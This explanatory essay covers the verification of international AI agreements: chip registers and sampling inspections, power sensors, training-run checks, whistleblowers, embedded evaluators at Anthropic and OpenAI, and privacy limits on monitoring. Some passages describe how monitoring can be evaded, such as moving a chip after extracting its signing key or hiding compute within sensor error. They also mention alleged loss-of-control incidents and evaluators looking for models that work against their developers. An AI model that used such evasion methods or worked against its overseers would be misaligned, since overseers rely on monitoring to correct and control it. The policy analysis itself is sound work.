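Governments have not created such an organisation. The American chip rule of November 2026 comes closest, because it makes licences for five countries depend partly on how well they control exports. But only one government judges the countries, and a country can pass without any rules on the safety of AI models.

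The import ban would be hard to apply. A ship inspector can see a cracked hull, but a customs officer can't tell from a car or an insurance policy whether an uncertified model helped to design it, and would have to rely on the exporter's word. The chip ban is more practical, since a chip is an object with a serial number.

Certification would also repeat FATF's main weakness if reviewers graded countries on their laws. As an inexpensive remedy, based on the shell-company experiment, the organisation could pose as a customer, try to rent large amounts of compute without saying who it was, and publish how often each country's providers agreed. These tests would check cloud companies but reveal much less about a developer that trains models for its own use.

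### An agency and a chip agreement

Belfield (2024) models his proposals in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* on nuclear safeguards. An International AI Agency would set common standards, monitor companies and large data centres, and help poorer countries benefit from AI. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would enforce these standards by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state unless the agency had found that it met them, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports to states without safeguards.

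He expects this to grow in stages, starting with joint testing by national AI safety institutes, then standards agreed at international summits, then remote monitoring and eventually inspections. He notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded. The early stages are already behind schedule. Governments had hoped to have proposals on dangerous levels of capability ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. They agreed on no such thresholds there, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even the summit's general declaration.

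The chip agreement would start with a register of who owns each advanced chip. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin it, in Belfield's view. Inspectors could then check chips at random. Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 registered chips and that somebody has removed 750 of them, or 0.75 per cent. If inspectors pick 300 entries from the register and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

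1 − (1 − 0.0075)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so a small team could do it in a few days. A chip can also answer a coded signal, and the delay before the answer arrives limits how far away it can be.

Three features that made the older arrangements effective are also present in frontier AI. Chip production has chokepoints, because many steps depend on one to three companies, whereas Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item. A data centre for frontier training is at least as easy to find as a uranium plant, since it may need as much electricity as a city. Exclusion also does growing harm, because a stock of chips falls behind within a few years, while uranium can be stored for decades. A developer that loses its chip supply therefore cannot stay at the frontier for long.

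All this assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute in a few places. Belfield says his case would be much weaker if that changed, either because methods improved or because training could be spread over many sites.

Nuclear inspectors also have an easier task, because they can judge much of the danger from where the uranium is and how enriched it is. An inspector who finds every AI chip in its rack still doesn't know what the chips are computing. AI also has no agreed equivalent of the 25-kilogram threshold for highly enriched uranium. Governments use training compute as a substitute, but two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

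Model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. If thieves copy the weights of a model that a company trained in a certified country, the chip agreement has failed without any breach of its terms. The agency would need rules on how developers guard their weights, and those rules would cover software and staff, which inspectors cannot check by counting or sealing.

Finally, the countries with the most AI would be the hardest to exclude. Belfield thinks that an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because of fears of espionage. That would leave a leading AI state outside the inspections. The United States would be inside them but hard to punish, because it would have most of the say over who received chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections, and FATF's founders applied its rule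 on shell companies worse than the islands they threatened to list. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan make machines and chips that American developers cannot do without, so they could in principle refuse to supply the United States if it broke the rules, but all three depend on it for their defence.

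## How can AI developers be monitored without creating unchecked power?

A register of AI chips would show who owns large amounts of computing power but reveal little about what they do with it. A monitor has to look inside a data centre or a company to find that out, and the same access could help it spy on users or steal a model.

### Four things to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four checks. A monitor has to establish that a company has described its reported work accurately, that this work obeys the rules, that the company does nothing else with the chips it has reported, and that it has no other chips.

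A company that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. If monitors catch 95 per cent of companies that remove chips from a known site but only 30 per cent of those that build a secret site, a careful cheat will build a secret site and escape 70 per cent of the time.

The table assumes that foreign or independent monitors do the checking. If the host state's own officials do it, every method also depends on their competence.

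| Method | What it can miss | What it needs from the host state | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Unregistered chips, and what any chip is computing | Consent to entry | Simple once there is a register |
| Location signals | Who is using a chip | Neither consent nor competence, if chip makers insist on them | Depends on chips that resist hacking |
| Power sensors | Small jobs within the margin of error | Consent to installation | Needs more research |
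| Training records | Work that nobody recorded | Consent to access | Needs more research |
| Inspectors who interview staff | Whatever staff agree to hide | Consent to entry and interviews | Possible within a year |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company keeps from them | Neither, but the company has to agree | Began in autumn 2026 |
| Whistleblowers | Secrets that a few loyal people share | Neither, though the state may punish them | Possible within a year |

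The paper by Baker and colleagues is a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been peer-reviewed. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so someone running a stolen model on a few dozen chips would mostly escape these methods.

### Checking 59 chips

Suppose that 500 of a data centre's 10,000 declared chips, or 5 per cent, are missing. If an inspector checks 59 entries from the register at random, the chance that she finds at least one gap is

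1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

The number of chips an inspector needs to check depends far more on the share that is missing than on the size of the site. If 5 per cent were missing, a sample of 59 would be enough even at a site with 100,000 chips. If 0.5 per cent were missing, she would have to check nearly 600.

This calculation fails if the company has put another 10,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse. Every chip on the register will be in its place, so she will find nothing missing even if she checks them all. Nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq before 1991. A monitor has to find the warehouse some other way, for example from chip makers' sales records, satellite images or somebody who works there.

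The calculation also assumes an honest inspector. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the company has bribed her, the chance that she reports a gap falls from 95 to 67 per cent. Checking all 10,000 chips would raise it only to 70 per cent. Sending a second inspector from a rival country, who draws her own sample, helps more. If her chance of being bribed is also 30 per cent and independent of the first inspector's, the chance that at least one reports a gap is about 89 per cent.

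Coded signals from a nearby computer can also show whether a chip has moved. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal and the answer take no more than 4 milliseconds in total, the answer must come from within 600 kilometres. An answer from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Johor, would take at least 25 milliseconds. However, the test locates the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answer, so anyone who extracted the key could leave it in Johor and take the chip to China.

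### What are the chips computing?

Chips draw more electricity under heavier load, so power sensors can show roughly how much computing a data centre does. But they cannot show whether the data centre is training a translation model or one that designs pathogens. Baker and colleagues therefore propose combining the sensors with records of training runs.

A developer normally saves copies of a model during training. The monitor picks one stretch of training, repeats it with the declared data and code on a computer that both sides trust, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. The monitor then adds up the computing that all the declared work should have needed and compares the total with the amount estimated from sensor readings. If the estimate is much higher, the developer has probably done computing work it did not declare.

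The comparison is only as precise as the sensors. If their estimate is accurate to within 3 per cent, the operator of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 3,000, which is four times the number at which the American rule of November 2026 starts to require a licence for Chinese customers. Training data is also hard to check completely. Baker and colleagues write that their methods should be able to verify a rule covering 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily all of it, and the remaining 10 per cent could easily include a few thousand papers on making viruses more infectious.

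The method also has unsolved technical problems. Monitors need a way to recognise data and code that a cheating developer has designed to pass a partial re-run, and a good estimate of how much electrical power an honestly reported job should use.

Chips could instead keep signed logs of their own activity. This would give the fullest view, and many chips already have some of the security features it would need. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions. Each side would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. China would be reluctant to rely on logs from chips designed by an American company, as would the United States with chips designed by Huawei. Monitoring devices on the cables between chips avoid part of this problem because both sides can examine them beforehand, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware.

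Baker and colleagues conclude that a determined state could probably evade the technical methods until much more research is done. For now, monitors would have to rely mainly on people.

### Staff who talk

Engineers often know what a monitor is trying to find out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that engineers could report hidden groups of chips, chips diverted as they left the factory, and forbidden research.

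Employees need protection before they will report violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes asylum for whistleblowers and ways of reporting that work even under intense state surveillance. Foreign inspectors would also interview other employees in neutral places, with guarantees of the employees' safety. The paper estimates that states could set up both the whistleblower protections and the interviews in less than a year.

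If n people know about a violation and each independently has a chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent when 200 people know and less than 10 per cent when ten do. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to reveal a large secret training run than the theft of a finished model, which a few people could carry out.

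But people's decisions about whether to speak are not independent, because a frightening government can silence nearly everyone at once. Nearly everyone in the Soviet biological weapons programme kept quiet. Offering money might persuade more people to speak, but according to the draft treaty, this may look like paying citizens to betray their countries, which could make a government less willing to sign.

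### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside an AI company with roughly the same access as its staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to host some permanently. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would adopt the same approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

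Anthropic and OpenAI first disagreed with the evaluators about what the evaluators could publish. On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over this, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report published by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports.

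Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for one evaluator, the nonprofit METR. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. These six may not see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can make them remove information in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic defined these categories in advance and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

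Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such business ties.

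OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers debug models. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo may publish what those employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

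The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Such checks were the first task in Amodei's proposal, so these agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and plans further embedded work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

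Full access would not have been enough for the three outside researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that these agents had significantly worse judgement than people, and one researcher said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. A monitor that relies on AI to read other AI systems' records may miss a problem even when nobody is hiding it.

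In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on confidential information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviewing employees, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

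Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom financial regulators place in large banks. But banks do not choose their supervisors, who have legal powers to demand documents and order changes, whereas an AI evaluator can only publish its findings or leave. Even legal powers do not guarantee that problems get fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023.

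Legislation could close some of this gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law. Courts already have more power than evaluators to obtain information. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, showed a loss of control. The claims are unproven, but a court can order OpenAI to produce documents that the company would not show to Apollo.

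### Showing the answer without the data

A scanner at a nightclub could show a green light for anyone over 18 without revealing the person's name or address. This is a simple case of structured transparency, in which an inspector learns the answer to an agreed question but does not see the underlying data.

A monitor could test a company's AI model through a hardware feature called confidential computing. The company encrypts its model, and the monitor encrypts its test questions. Both examine the program that will run the test. The hardware then decrypts the model and the questions internally, runs only that program, and releases a signed result such as "pass" or "fail". The company cannot prepare the model for the questions because it never sees them, and the monitor cannot copy the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined,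 a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

A pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit of information. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A spy who received 1,000 answers a day would need more than 40 million years to copy it.

Even a single answer can help a spy, for instance by revealing that a rival's model can break into a particular kind of server. The company therefore has a legitimate reason to want to see the questions, but seeing them would let it cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest that the program could limit what the monitor may ask. A neutral panel could also review the questions, if both sides trusted it.

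Baker and colleagues doubt that today's hardware is secure enough for this technology to work well against a powerful state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes an AI inspector that would read secret files and report only a conclusion. In June 2025, the paper estimated that such an inspector was one to four years away.

### Provably beneficial surveillance

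The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) asks in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* whether the same idea could apply to surveillance of a whole society. He takes Bostrom's argument seriously but dislikes Bostrom's freedom tags. He asks whether people could design a system that detected and suppressed catastrophic risks but left everyone at least as free as they are today, with many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology.

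Nielsen prefers the goal of provably beneficial surveillance to that of provably safe AI. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He thinks provably safe AI would work only if well-meaning people built the most powerful systems, while surveillance could also stop people who meant harm.

He is hopeful because designers have hardly tried to build safeguards into monitoring systems. Most existing systems have little outside oversight and no real competition, and they rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives. He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet seems to have done people relatively little harm.

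The comparison with Apple is weak evidence, as Nielsen partly recognises, because Apple cannot arrest him. Harm from surveillance can also be hard to see. A list of the Stasi's individual abuses would not have revealed its lasting effects on trust and incomes. Nielsen considers surveillance useful partly because it is naturally a monopoly, yet he wants competition to keep those who run it honest. Separate organisations could compete to audit a single system, which might satisfy both aims.

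Nielsen sketches his idea and leaves the design for later work. It would be much easier to try on a few hundred data centres than on eight billion people, because monitoring data centres doesn't require watching people's private lives.

### Rules for a data centre in Johor

Monitoring data centres could expose the people who use them. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, companies would declare their chips, models and usage data, including what people type, in encrypted form. A host government that could read this data could search for everyone who had asked an AI model how to organise a strike.

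Suppose foreign inspectors monitor a data centre in Johor that Malaysian, American and Chinese companies share. A reasonable set of rules would let them see chip counts, total computing and test results, but not users' messages. They could use the information only to enforce the agreed AI rules and could not pass it to the police or the tax office. Random checks would need no warrant, but a search of a particular company would need approval from a Malaysian judge and from a panel that included the foreign governments. The company could appeal within a few days, before its results left the building. Inspectors would delete their data after two years, and the arrangement would end after five unless Malaysia's parliament renewed it.

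A government that owned an AI company might try to inspect its rivals at inconvenient moments. A public lottery would make this harder and give outsiders a way to detect it. If a state-owned company ran 20 of 100 data centres and a fair lottery picked ten a year for inspection, the company would have about a 10 per cent chance of escaping inspection in any one year and about a 1 per cent chance of escaping it two years running.

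Some monitoring equipment could also block forbidden computing, so whoever controlled it could shut down a competitor or an opposition newspaper's servers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Requiring both the host and the foreign monitor to agree would protect each from the other, but it would do little to protect a dissident whom both dislike.

Foreign monitors also have a record of spying. In early 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the United Nations inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Later that year the Security Council replaced the team, which had borrowed many of its experts from governments, with one whose inspectors were United Nations employees. For AI, Baker and colleagues propose two safeguards that hosts have good reason to insist on: both sides would examine every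 device beforehand, and sensitive data would be analysed on computers that release very little information.

These rules assume that Malaysia has judges who can refuse a government request. In a country without such judges, an international tribunal would have to approve searches and hear appeals. Local voters could not remove the tribunal's members, so it would have the same weakness as the American blacklist that Malaysia had to enforce.

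### What happens in an emergency?

All these limits depend on governments having the time and the will to respect them. A warrant may come too late if an AI system is already attacking hospitals, and after an attack few politicians will defend a rule that seems to have helped the attacker.

France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Within two weeks, officials used it to put about two dozen climate campaigners under house arrest before a United Nations summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and shortly before it ended in 2017, a new law made versions of several emergency powers permanent. France had courts, elections and a free press throughout. Safeguards can also fail without an emergency, as when Trump's dismissals left the American privacy oversight board without a quorum.

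The problem of speed is easier to solve. The law could let a monitor pause a cluster for three days without a warrant, as long as a judge reviewed the order before it expired. Carnegie estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $550 million. At that rate, a three-day pause would cost about $4.5 million, which the government could refund if the alarm was false. Searching users' messages would still need a warrant beforehand, because nobody can undo a search.

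Expiry dates make it a little harder for governments to keep emergency powers. The law that the NSA had used to collect telephone records lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress had to pass a reform the next day to restore the parts it wanted. But Congress had renewed the same law several times before Snowden's leak. Opponents can use an expiry date to end a power only if they know how the government has used that power.

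Physical limits on monitoring are harder to suspend than legal ones. A power meter records only electricity, so even an emergency decree would not let a government use it to read people's messages. The government would have to install other equipment or order the company to cooperate, and engineers and lawyers would notice. A ruler who controls the courts could still do this. Where courts are weak, it is therefore safer for monitors to collect chip counts and power readings but not users' messages, although they will then miss more misuse by small groups.
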